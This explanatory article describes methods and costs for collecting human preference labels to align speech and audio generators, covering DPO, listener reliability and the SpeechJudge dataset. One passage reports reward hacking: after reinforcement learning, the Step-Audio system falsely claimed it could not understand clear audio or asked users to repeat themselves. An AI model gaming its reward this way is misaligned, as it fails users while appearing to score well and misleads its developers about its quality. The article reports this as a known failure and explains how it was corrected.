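# Reducing the cost of human preference labels when aligning speech and audio generators

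## What a preference label is and why it costs more for sound

A preference label is a listener's judgement of which of two audio clips generated from the same input is better, or of whether a single clip is acceptable. Developers of speech, music and sound-effect generators use these labels to adjust a generator after its main training, so that its output moves closer to what people like to hear. Researchers call this step preference alignment. It developed around written text, where people compare two answers from a chatbot, and its mathematics carried over to sound with few changes. Labels cost more for sound because a person has to listen to the whole clip to judge it. Much of the research on aligning audio generators is therefore about using fewer or cheaper human judgements.

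### What a generator learns before anyone judges it

Many current speech generators are language models that predict sound instead of words. A codec, a network that compresses audio, turns a recording into a sequence of discrete codes, or tokens, and the language model learns to continue such sequences. *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical text-to-speech (TTS) system. Its codec cuts speech into 50 frames a second and represents each frame with 8 codes, so ten seconds of speech becomes 4,000 codes. The model receives a text and a three-second sample of the speaker's voice and predicts the codes, which a decoder turns into a waveform. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for each code in a real recording is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that code.

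Diffusion models are another approach, common for music and sound effects. Engineers add noise to real recordings and train a network to remove it. To generate audio, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step. Flow matching is similar, but the network learns which direction to move in at each moment on the way from noise to audio, often in fewer steps. Some systems combine these methods with token generation. *Next Tokens Denoising for Speech Synthesis* (2025) describes a model that generates speech tokens in blocks of 25, about two seconds of sound, using a few steps of flow matching inside each block.

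All of these objectives measure how well a network reproduces its training recordings. Listeners have no such recording to compare with, so they judge whether the voice sounds natural and the words are right. Stress on the wrong syllable changes only a few codes out of thousands, so it may barely affect the loss even though anyone would notice it. Tian and colleagues warn that people do not necessarily prefer a more probable sequence, and *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about models that clean up noisy speech. Imitation also reproduces flaws in the training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of code, where a model trained on everything programmers write learns their mistakes along with their best work. Audio collections likewise mix good recordings with mumbled sentences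 and recordings made with bad microphones, and the training loss does not distinguish between them.

### From comparisons to a trained generator

The standard pipeline starts with a generator that has finished its ordinary training. Engineers give it an input $x$, such as a sentence to speak, sample two outputs, and ask a person which is better. The preferred output $y_w$ and the rejected output $y_l$ form a preference pair.

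A pile of such pairs covers only the clips that people heard. To score new clips, engineers fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ given the input $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of output $y$ for that input, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared scale of quality. If half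 the listeners like a breathy voice and half dislike it, the model gives breathy and non-breathy versions equal rewards.

Next comes the optimisation. Engineers train the generator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the generator, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before alignment. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over inputs and the generator's own outputs. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

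The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on. It also keeps the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, applied it at every token for this reason. A generator that drifts too far can raise its score without getting better, which researchers call reward hacking. In the systematic review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe an example from the speech system Step-Audio. After reinforcement learning, the model asked users to repeat themselves or said it could not understand clear audio. Its developers added these responses to the next round of reward training as rejected answers.

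Rafailov and colleagues found that the separate reward model can drop out of this pipeline. For any reward $r$, the generator that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

It is the old generator with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible output, which is impractical. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for both clips in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

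$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\big(m_\theta(x,y_w)-m_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big)\Big], \qquad m_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. The term $m_\theta(x,y)$ compares the probability of a clip under the generator in training with its probability under the frozen copy. At the start the two generators are identical, so $m_\theta$ is zero for both clips and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the generator favours the preferred clip over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does. Pairs that the generator still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. The loss depends only on the difference in $m_\theta$ between the two clips, so it can fall even while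 both become less probable. For a language model over codes, the probability of a clip is the product of the probabilities of its codes. This probability is harder to compute for diffusion models, so versions of DPO for them use the denoising error instead. Related losses also accept a good or bad label on a single clip.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in text, keeps the explicit score. The generator produces a group of outputs for one input, and a reward model scores them. Each output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average outputs more likely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. Paying people to listen to 64 clips for every input during training would be impractical, so GRPO for sound depends on an automatic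 scorer.

### How little of this work exists for sound

The review by Broukhim and colleagues gives the best available count up to early 2025. On 19 March 2025 they searched Google Scholar for works from 2020 onward whose full text contained "audio", "music" or "acoustic" together with "preference learning", "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), "DPO" or "KTO" (a method for single-clip labels). They found 116 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and from two conferences and one journal in speech and acoustics. They also screened the most-cited fifth of each year's matches on the preprint server arXiv, another 345 papers, and added 60 works that the selected papers cited. Of these 521 records they kept 30, or 6%.

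That percentage looks worse than it is because the denominator covers everything a full-text search caught, including 92 surveys and 157 papers that apply preference learning to something other than audio. The absolute number, 30 works, is more informative. Half of them are on emotion recognition, mostly in speech, and only nine are on audio generation.

Human labels are rarer still. The review lists eleven works that use modern methods, meaning reinforcement learning or DPO. Four rely only on synthetic labels, which come from a program or model instead of a listener, and three use automatic scores and no preference labels. Two, the music generator MusicRL and Step-Audio, mix human and synthetic labels. The review classifies the last two as using only human labels, but it elsewhere lists one of them, a study of speech enhancement, among works without preference data. If that study is excluded,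 only the sound-effects project BATON trained on human preferences alone.

A team with no budget for listeners also can't simply download existing judgements. The review identifies six datasets in which people compared audio clips directly. Four are public, but the works that used them dealt with emotion recognition or music search. The MusicRL comparisons were used to train a generator, but they are not public.

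These counts are probably too low, because one person did all the screening and a citation threshold tends to exclude recent papers. They also miss papers published since the search, such as *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) and *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026). The reviewers suggest that the field is so small because of missing datasets, commercial secrecy and the expense of labelling. They did not test that explanation, but the expense is easy to trace.

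### Where the money goes

Comparing two audio clips takes longer than comparing two written answers, because people can skim text side by side but have to play clips one after the other at their own speed. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured the difference by giving some people chatbot replies to read and others the same replies as synthetic speech. The audio group had to play each clip to the end the first time. Audio trials took 136 seconds on average, compared with 79 for text, partly because the audio group also had to rate each clip's sound quality.

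Listening to replies in sequence causes bias as well as delay. Participants gave higher ratings to whichever reply came second. The effect was about as strong for text, which the experimenters also showed one reply at a time. A side-by-side layout can avoid the bias for text, but not for long audio. Varying the order across listeners evens out the average but increases disagreement between individuals. In 23% of the audio trials, people went back to the first clip after hearing the second, which takes more time but may help their judgement.

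Listeners may also have to compare a synthetic voice that gets every word right but sounds robotic with an expressive one that drops a syllable. If the only question is "which is better?", each listener decides privately how to weigh such faults. Separate questions about wording, naturalness and emotion give clearer information, but each takes more attention and perhaps another hearing.

The listener also has to know the language. Accent and intonation carry social meaning that an outsider may miss, and a tone that sounds professional in one culture can sound wrong in another. Most studies in the 2025 review cover English or Mandarin, so a developer working in a smaller language has few existing labels to reuse. There are also fewer native listeners to hire.

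Preference labels also become outdated as the generator changes. They reflect the faults of the version that produced the clips, and training may remove those faults and introduce others. *DeepSeekMath* notes more generally that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to guide a generator that has improved. It therefore continued training the reward model on new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. When the labels come from people, each such update requires them to listen to more clips.

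The basic bill is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{pairs} \times \text{listeners per pair} \times \text{seconds per judgement} \times \text{wage per second}$$

In a hypothetical but plausible case, three listeners judge each of 10,000 pairs, and each judgement takes 30 seconds. At 12 dollars an hour, the rate Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly paid, each judgement costs 10 cents, so the 30,000 judgements take 250 hours and cost 3,000 dollars. Recruitment, quality checks and repeats cost extra. The checks are needed because 7 of the 53 people in the audio group of that experiment failed a test in which one of the two replies was nonsense. At 136 seconds per judgement, the time a full audio trial took in that experiment, the same 30,000 judgements would cost 13,600 dollars. Each new round of judgements for a changed generator incurs the full cost again.

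A method can reduce any of these factors by learning from fewer pairs, asking fewer listeners about each pair, or shortening each judgement, for instance by asking for a verdict on one clip instead of a comparison of two. These savings interact. For example, labels from a single listener per pair are noisier, so the generator may need more pairs to learn the same thing. A method can also replace human labellers entirely with a rule, a metric or another model that picks the winner. Labelling then takes only computing time, though someone still has to listen at the end to find out whether the generator has improved.

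## How many listeners a reliable label needs

DPO uses a pair in the same way whether one person or nine people chose the winner, so using fewer listeners per pair is an obvious way to cut labeling costs. How far developers can reduce the number depends on how well listeners agree with each other, which in turn depends on the task they are given.

### The main test formats

In the simplest format, a listener hears one clip and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average of these ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). The method comes from telephone engineering, where the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, standardised it. The ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996) is still in force, and its *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021) gives advice on running such tests online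 instead of in a laboratory.

Listeners in a MOS test never compare two systems directly, so differences in their personal standards can hide small differences between the systems. In a comparative test, the listener hears two versions of the same sentence and grades the difference, usually from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average is the comparative mean opinion score (CMOS). The 1996 standard added a procedure of this kind. FORCE Technology's *ITU-T P.800 methods* explains that one of the two clips in this procedure is a hidden reference.

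Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Speech*, showed that direct comparisons can detect a difference that separate ratings miss. They compared four existing TTS systems with human recordings, using 50 sentences and 20 judges per sentence. The best of the four, VITS, had a MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for the recordings, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). When judges compared the clips directly, VITS scored −0.19 against the recordings, a result chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003). For a single system, the two tests take about the same listening time, because a thousand comparisons involve 2,000 clips, and so do a thousand ratings of the system plus a thousand of the recordings.

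An A/B test asks listeners which of two clips is better, sometimes allowing a tie, instead of asking for grades, and produces a win rate. Bradley–Terry models and DPO need these pairwise choices, and untrained people understand the question immediately. But a vote records a narrow preference and an overwhelming one in the same way. Votes are also hard to correct afterwards. If listeners favour whichever clip they heard last, an analyst can adjust ratings for the average effect but, as Broukhim and colleagues point out, cannot adjust a single vote.

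MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", is more elaborate. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) defines it for systems that noticeably damage a recording, such as codecs at low data rates. The listener rates each version of the same recording on its own slider from 0 to 100 and can switch between versions at will. A test of eight systems needs eleven sliders, because the listener also rates a hidden copy of the original and two "anchors", which are copies without any sound above about 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz respectively.

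ITU uses the hidden copies to screen out careless listeners. It excludes anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or the better anchor above 90 on more than 15%. It also asks for experienced, specially trained listeners and for clips of about 10 seconds, because the beginning and end of longer clips tend to dominate the rating. Under these conditions, 20 listeners are often enough to rank whole systems over at least five recordings, but this does not mean that every pair in a training set needs 20 listeners.

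MUSHRA is better for testing codecs than generators because a song made from a text prompt has no original to serve as the reference. The ITU complains that people often use the name "MUSHRA" for tests without a reference or anchors.

In all these formats, a clip's rating can depend on the other clips in the test. MUSHRA listeners compare each version with the others as well as with the original, and *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, a tutorial from AudioLabs Erlangen, notes that even the reference's score depends on context. Listeners also tend to spread their ratings across the whole scale, so a voice that gets a 4 among robotic voices might get a 3 among recordings of actors. Adding listeners does not remove this bias, since they all hear the same set of clips. Fora Soft, a software company, warns that the same clip's score can differ by half a point between two laboratories.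 ITU (2016) therefore specifies the minimum information that should accompany a MOS so that readers can interpret it.

### Turning old ratings into pairs

Speech researchers have collected MOS ratings for years, and reusing them requires no new listening. In *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment*, Shi, Ai and Ling (2025) built pairs from BVCC, a collection of 7,106 English clips, each rated by eight listeners. Most of the clips came from speech-synthesis and voice-conversion competitions. In each pair, the clip with the higher average rating won.

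The researchers formed the pairs in two ways. For pairs with matching words, a speech recogniser transcribed the clips, a clustering program grouped those with the same text, and they took every possible pair within each group. This gave 4,829 training pairs. For pairs with different words, they took every combination of two systems and drew one clip at random from each. The 175 systems in the training set gave 175 × 174 / 2 = 15,225 pairs.

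Shi and colleagues then trained a network to pick the winner. It estimates a MOS for each clip, $\hat{s}_x$ and $\hat{s}_y$, and converts the difference into a preference score:

$$\hat{s}_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-(\hat{s}_x-\hat{s}_y)}} - 1$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With matching words in training and testing, the network chose the higher-rated clip in 79.0% of English test pairs. On Mandarin clips from another competition, its accuracy was 70.5%. These figures fell to 75.0% and 65.4% when the researchers trained it only on which clip won, without the MOS values, so reducing ratings to winners discarded useful information.

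Turning average ratings into preference labels also makes weak evidence look strong, because a close pair gets the same label as one with a gap of three points. With eight listeners, one person changing one rating by one point moves the average by 0.125, which can reverse the order of a close pair. The test labels also came from MOS ratings, so the 79% measures agreement with those labels, not with people who compared the two clips directly.

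Recycled pairs seem better suited to training a scorer than a generator. DPO needs two outputs for the same input, which rules out most of the pairs with different words. The remaining clips come from old systems whose faults a current generator may not share.

### How agreement grows with the panel

*Same Words, Different Judgments*, the UC San Diego experiment that supplied the trial times in the previous section, measured how reliability depends on the number of raters. Broukhim and colleagues drew 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and took two replies to each. A TTS model turned all 200 replies into speech in one neutral voice. Of the 106 people they recruited, half read the replies and half heard them. Each person judged 20 prompts, rating both replies from 1 to 100 on a slider without visible numbers and then choosing a winner or a tie. Excluding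 those who failed the attention check left 94 people and about nine ratings per clip.

Their main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the clips:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}+\sigma^2_{\text{listener}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{clip}}$ is the variance due to real differences between clips, and $\sigma^2_{\text{listener}}$ is the variance due to some people rating everything higher than others do. The last term covers individual taste and lapses of attention. For a single rater, the share of variance due to clips, written ICC(2,1), was .312 for audio and .241 for text. More than two thirds of the variation in one listener's ratings therefore did not reflect shared opinions about the clips. The average over the whole panel was much more reliable, with an ICC(2,k)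 of .806 for audio and .738 for text. The differences between audio and text could be due to chance (p = .09 and .12). Audio trials took much longer, but listeners showed no sign of agreeing less than readers did.

A short derivation shows why the average is so much better. Scale the ratings so that their total variance is 1. The clips then contribute $\rho$ and everything else contributes $1-\rho$. Averaging over $k$ independent listeners leaves the clip part alone and divides the rest by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

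$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Raters per clip | Audio (ρ = .312) | Text (ρ = .241) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .312 | .241 |
| 2 | .476 | .388 |
| 3 | .576 | .488 |
| 4 | .645 | .559 |
| 7 | .760 | .690 |
| 9 | .803 | .741 |

The first two extra listeners add .264 to the reliability of an audio rating. Going from seven to nine adds only .043.

Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three to four raters and good reliability about nine. They apply a guideline by Koo and Li (2016), which sets the lower limit at .5 for moderate reliability and .75 for good. By the formula, audio passes .5 with three raters and text with four, which matches their conclusion. For good reliability, the point estimates are seven raters for audio and ten for text. Nine is roughly the size of the panels in the experiment, and the only size for which the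 researchers had a full set of ratings. Seven is the best guess for audio from these data, but nine leaves a small margin. That margin may be worthwhile because the 95% confidence interval for the audio panel runs from .732 to .848, which starts just below the limit for good reliability.

Both numbers depend on the clips and the listeners. The ICC is lower when the clips are similar, so the same listeners look less reliable. When the researchers recalculated the audio figure on a subset of 30 prompts, it fell from .312 to .173. At that level, good reliability would take 15 listeners. The figure was .154 in a follow-up with another synthetic voice, which listeners found much worse in sound quality. In another follow-up it fell to .032, which the researchers traced to 10 of the 22 participants, who gave nearly the same rating to everything.

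The ICC of .806 describes ratings of all 200 clips, including differences between prompts, whereas a preference label depends only on two replies to the same prompt. It therefore doesn't mean that the panel picks the right winner 81% of the time. Listeners agreed much less about winners. A single listener matched the full audio panel's winner on 60% of prompts, where guessing would give about 50%. On one subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of the audio panel chose the same winner only 56% of the time. Developers who buy one vote per pair can expect many wrong labels, but whether a majority vote is a better use of money than more pairs is a separate question.

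### The same words, read and heard

Reusing the many preferences that people have already given after reading would cost less than collecting new ones from listeners, but Broukhim and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume preferences from text carry over to speech. In their study, the text and audio panels preferred the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what coin flips would give.

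The 53% alone is weak support for that conclusion. If half an audio panel agrees with the other half only 56% of the time, two panels could disagree this often even if hearing had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because the half-panels are smaller and the subset of prompts is less reliable, but the study's appendix also treats disagreement as real only when it exceeds this kind of noise. Better evidence comes from a statistical model of the individual ratings, which fitted significantly better when it allowed the effect of hearing to differ between prompts.

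The largest reversals between readers and listeners suggest why. When asked for an interesting fact about fish, one chatbot gave three facts and another gave one. Readers rated the longer reply 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners rated them 58 and 91. In another case, a reply ended with an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers barely minded, since they could skip it, but listeners rated that reply 34 and the alternative 75.

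Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different design. They collected three judgements of each of GPT-4's replies to 80 prompts, in text and in audio, on a scale from 0 to 2. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. The score for suitable length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, and for a suitable amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59. For both measures, about nine in ten low scores were for too much length or information rather than too little.

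They then paid for new labels instead of converting old ones. Their dataset, SpeechPref, contains about 20,000 pairs of spoken replies, which annotators judged without seeing the text. Before starting, each annotator judged ten examples that the researchers had also judged, and repeated the exercise until agreement was high enough. The researchers used the pairs to train two chatbots with DPO. DPO plus a prompt beat the same prompt alone by 19.2 percentage points for one chatbot and 10 for the other.

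Even listeners' ratings need care when they are converted into preference pairs. When people in the San Diego experiment declared a winner, their ratings of the two replies differed by a median of 20 points in audio and 34 in text. A developer who discards gaps below, say, 30 points would keep most of these preferences in text but lose most of them in audio. The order of the clips also matters, because the second reply had a 2.6-point advantage. That is small beside a gap of 20 but can decide a close pair.

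The main limit of both studies is that people judged what a chatbot said. In the San Diego experiment, the same voice read both replies, and listeners rated sound quality on a separate slider. Nobody compared two voices reading the same sentence, which is the usual task when aligning a TTS model. Agreement on naturalness might be higher, because a robotic voice is obvious, or lower, because two samples from one generator often sound almost alike. A developer would do better to estimate $\rho$ from a pilot with the actual clips and use it in the formula than to copy the number nine.

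### Spending fewer listeners on easy pairs

Some pairs need fewer listeners than others, and Broukhim and colleagues tested whether a machine can identify them in advance. They had GPT-4o's audio model rate every clip ten times, then calculated the gap between the average ratings of the two replies in each pair. Human raters tended to agree more when the gap was wider, though the correlation was weak (.23 for audio). The correlation was somewhat stronger with two other models, at .32 and .40.

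To turn this into a rule, they repeatedly drew small groups from the existing panel and checked how many listeners it took to match the full panel's choice. A single listener matched the panel 76% of the time in the fifth of audio prompts where the machine's ratings differed most, and 52% of the time in the fifth where they differed least. On average, the choice settled after 2.3 listeners in the first group of prompts and 3.3 in the second. Their rule assigns two listeners when the machine's ratings differ by more than 9 points in audio (23 in text), and three otherwise. The machine's ratings determine only how many people are asked, so its biases cannot directly determine the winner.

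The researchers put the saving at about 33%, but this applies only to the prompts that drop from three listeners to two, which were 20 of the 99 in the audio data. Overall, the rule would need 20 × 2 + 79 × 3 = 277 judgements instead of 297, just under 7% fewer. The test also favours the rule, because the small groups came from the same panel that defined the right answer, and the 9-point cut-off came from the same prompts. The cut-off would need recalibrating for another model, since the other two models' ratings were more widely spread. Three listeners are also few for the remaining prompts, where settling the choice took between 3.3 and 4.0 listeners on average.

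### What it costs to prove an improvement

However a team obtains its training labels, it needs people at the end to compare the new generator with the old one. In an A/B test the number of judgements depends on the true win rate $p$ of the new generator. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that a real improvement of this size would show up in four tests out of five, the usual approximation is

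$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

By the formula, detecting a win rate of 60% requires 194 judgements, 55% requires about 780, and 52% requires about 4,900. Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, so small improvements quickly become expensive to detect.

At the previous section's assumed 30 seconds and 10 cents per judgement, 780 judgements take 6.5 hours and cost 78 dollars. This is far less than the 3,000 dollars for the hypothetical training set, but a team pays it again for every version it tests. Ties raise the cost if the analyst discards them. On one subset of prompts in the San Diego experiment, listeners declared a tie in 34% of audio trials, and at that rate 780 decisive votes would take about 1,180 judgements.

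Stopping a listening test early is a risky way to save money. The ITU allows experimenters to analyse a MUSHRA test as it runs and stop once the result is significant. Unless they correct for the repeated checks, their chance of declaring an improvement that isn't there rises above 5%.

The formula also assumes independent judgements, but 20 people's judgements of the same pair are not independent evidence about the generator. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, 780 judgements from 20 listeners on each of 39 sentences count as 780 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 270 independent ones. With two listeners on each of 390 sentences, the same number of judgements counts as about 710. A reliable label for one pair takes several listeners, but a test of the whole generator gains more from extra sentences than from extra listeners per sentence.

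## Buying labels at scale: SpeechJudge

The most direct way to get preference labels is to pay for them. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) paid for human verdicts on 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips. They set some pairs aside as a benchmark and trained two reward models on most of the remaining usable ones. We can use their figures to work out what each label cost, how reliable it was, and whether the money could have been better spent.

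### What 70,000 dollars bought

Six zero-shot TTS models produced the clips from Chinese, English and mixed-language text. The voice samples they copied included ordinary, emotional, accented and whispered speech, as well as characters from a video game. Some pairs contained two outputs from the same model, and others contained outputs from two different models.

Over two months, 69 professional annotators in China compared pairs of clips. For each pair, they marked whether each clip read the text correctly, then graded which sounded more natural on a five-step scale from "A is significantly more natural" through a tie to "B is significantly more natural". Their instructions were to use headphones and to ignore small word errors when judging naturalness. Native speakers judged the Chinese clips, and people who had learned English as a second language judged the English and mixed clips.

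Two listeners judged every pair, and a third joined only if they disagreed. Pairs averaged 2.49 judgements, so about half needed the third listener. Using three listeners throughout would have taken about 50,000 more judgements without changing any majority verdict, because one listener cannot outvote two who agree. The rule loses some information about confidence, since it cannot distinguish chance agreement between two listeners from agreement that a third would have shared.

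Zhang and colleagues estimate the market value of this work at over 500,000 RMB, or about 70,000 dollars. That is 71 cents per pair and 28 cents per judgement. The hypothetical example in the first section assumed 10 cents, but these listeners also checked the wording of both clips.

SpeechJudge measured agreement after reducing the five grades to "A", "B" and "tie". All listeners gave the same answer on 51.5% of pairs. Another 17.2% had weak agreement, where two listeners picked the same winner and the third called a tie, or two called a tie and the third picked a winner. On the remaining 31.3%, two listeners picked the same winner and the third picked the opposite one, or all three gave different answers. Two randomly chosen listeners agreed 50.7% of the time, or 69.0% with ties removed. For ordinary speech with ties removed, they agreed 74.4% of the time in Chinese and 61.7% in English.

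Many of the purchased pairs were not used to train the reward models. Dropping ties left 79,000 pairs. The researchers then found that when one clip was much harder to understand, listeners tended to call it less natural too, which hid the subtler differences they wanted to capture. They therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points, which left 44,000. They set aside 1,000 of these for the benchmark and 1,000 for choosing between versions of the models, leaving 42,000 for training. The total price came to about 1.67 dollars per training pair.

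### Automatic measures on the benchmark

In the benchmark, a metric or model picks the more natural clip in each of 1,000 pairs, so guessing gives about 50%. In 2025, UTMOS, a network that estimates MOS, matched the listeners on 53.7% of pairs. Choosing the clip with the lower WER gave 57.9%, as did DNSMOS, another MOS predictor. The best audio language model was Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash at 69.1%, ahead of GPT-4o Audio at 67.4%.

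Newer audio models have come out since then, so 69.1% is not a current ceiling. Later measurements of the older metrics look similar, though. *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 498 other pairs and found 50.2% for UTMOS, 59.2% for WER and 60.4% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its listeners also considered wording and similarity to the target speaker, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

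The SpeechJudge benchmark is easier than ordinary judging because it includes only pairs on which every listener chose the same winner. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini to analyse the clips before scoring them, it matched the human label on 70.5% of the benchmark pairs but only 60% of the training pairs (about 25,000 of 42,000). The two sets also differ in their mix of languages and styles, so unanimity may not explain the whole gap.

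The selection has the opposite effect on WER, because the 12-point limit removed the pairs WER can judge best, those in which one clip had many more wrong words. WER's 57.9% is therefore weak evidence of how useful it would be for a generator that still garbles sentences.

### A score or a written verdict

Both reward models start from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio and outputs text. For the first, a scalar reward model, the researchers added a layer that outputs one score per clip and trained the model with the Bradley–Terry formula. It gave the right clip the higher score in 72.7% of benchmark pairs.

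The second, a generative reward model, writes a short analysis of each clip's intonation, rhythm and articulation, then scores both clips from 1 to 10 and picks the one with the higher score. Qwen did not do this well with prompting alone. Its accuracy fell from 60.6% to 52.9% when the prompt asked for an analysis first, and to between 48% and 53% when the prompt included up to 16 pairs that people had judged.

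The researchers therefore trained it in two stages:

1. In the supervised stage, Gemini-2.5-Flash analysed all 42,000 training pairs. On about 25,000 of them it reached the same verdict as the listeners, and Qwen learned to reproduce those analyses word by word.
2. The other 17,000 pairs, on which Gemini had disagreed with the listeners, became the hard cases for reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. Qwen wrote eight analyses of each pair. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the human label and −1 otherwise . The reward depended only on the verdict, so Qwen was free to change how it argued.

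The researchers also tested the models on 500 sentences read by two professional voice actors. Each pair contained the actor's recording and a commercial system's copy of the voice, and the actor's recording counted as the right answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Actor against copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained for this task | 60.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% | 50.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 72.7% | 50.4% |
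| Generative, supervised stage only | 75.3% | 40.8% |
| Generative, both stages | 77.2% | 62.4% |
| Generative, majority of ten samples | 79.4% | 63.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, the 4.5-point gap between the scalar model and the finished generative one is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.9 points that reinforcement learning added on the benchmark are less certain, but it made a large difference on the actors' recordings, where the scalar model did no better than guessing. A developer whose generator already sounds close to human should expect much less than 77% from either model, although nobody asked listeners whether the actors sounded more natural than these copies.

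The generative model's lead may be due partly to the 25,000 Gemini analyses it learned from, which the scalar model never received, and not only to the analyses it writes. Those it writes are not fully reliable as explanations. Speech researchers rated how sensible they were on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.17, where 2 means that the overall tendency is right but the details are coarse or partly wrong. Writing them also takes computing time, and taking the majority of ten samples takes ten times as much.

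In its remaining mistakes, the generative model sometimes chose a clean but robotic clip over a livelier one with slight background noise, or penalised very emotional speech as unnatural. A generator trained on such scores could learn to speak more flatly.

### Choosing clips and training a generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have it choose among a generator's outputs, leaving the generator unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen's speech generator to produce 100 readings of each of a set of difficult texts, and each reward model selected the best one. Listeners then compared that reading with a random one from the same hundred. Both models' choices won more often than they lost, and the generative reward model's choices did better. This method needs no further training, but it requires generating 100 clips for every finished one.

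The SpeechJudge paper also compared four ways of training a small TTS model that had not contributed any clips to the dataset. The first applied DPO to labels from INTP, an earlier dataset of intelligibility preferences, and the second applied it to SpeechJudge's own labels. In the third, the generative reward model relabelled the INTP pairs before DPO. The fourth was online DPO, in which the TTS model produces new pairs as it trains and the reward model picks the winners. Experienced speech researchers judged 70 samples per system, with at least three ratings each.

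| Training | Correct wording | Naturalness against the original (CMOS) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0 |
| DPO on INTP labels | 87% | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| DPO on SpeechJudge labels | 91% | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| DPO on INTP pairs, relabelled | 91% | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Online DPO with the reward model | 90% | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

All four methods helped, but the naturalness ranges overlap, so the experiment does not establish which is best. The purchased naturalness labels, used directly, improved naturalness no more than intelligibility labels did. This may be because the SpeechJudge pairs came from other generators, whose faults the new model may not have shared.

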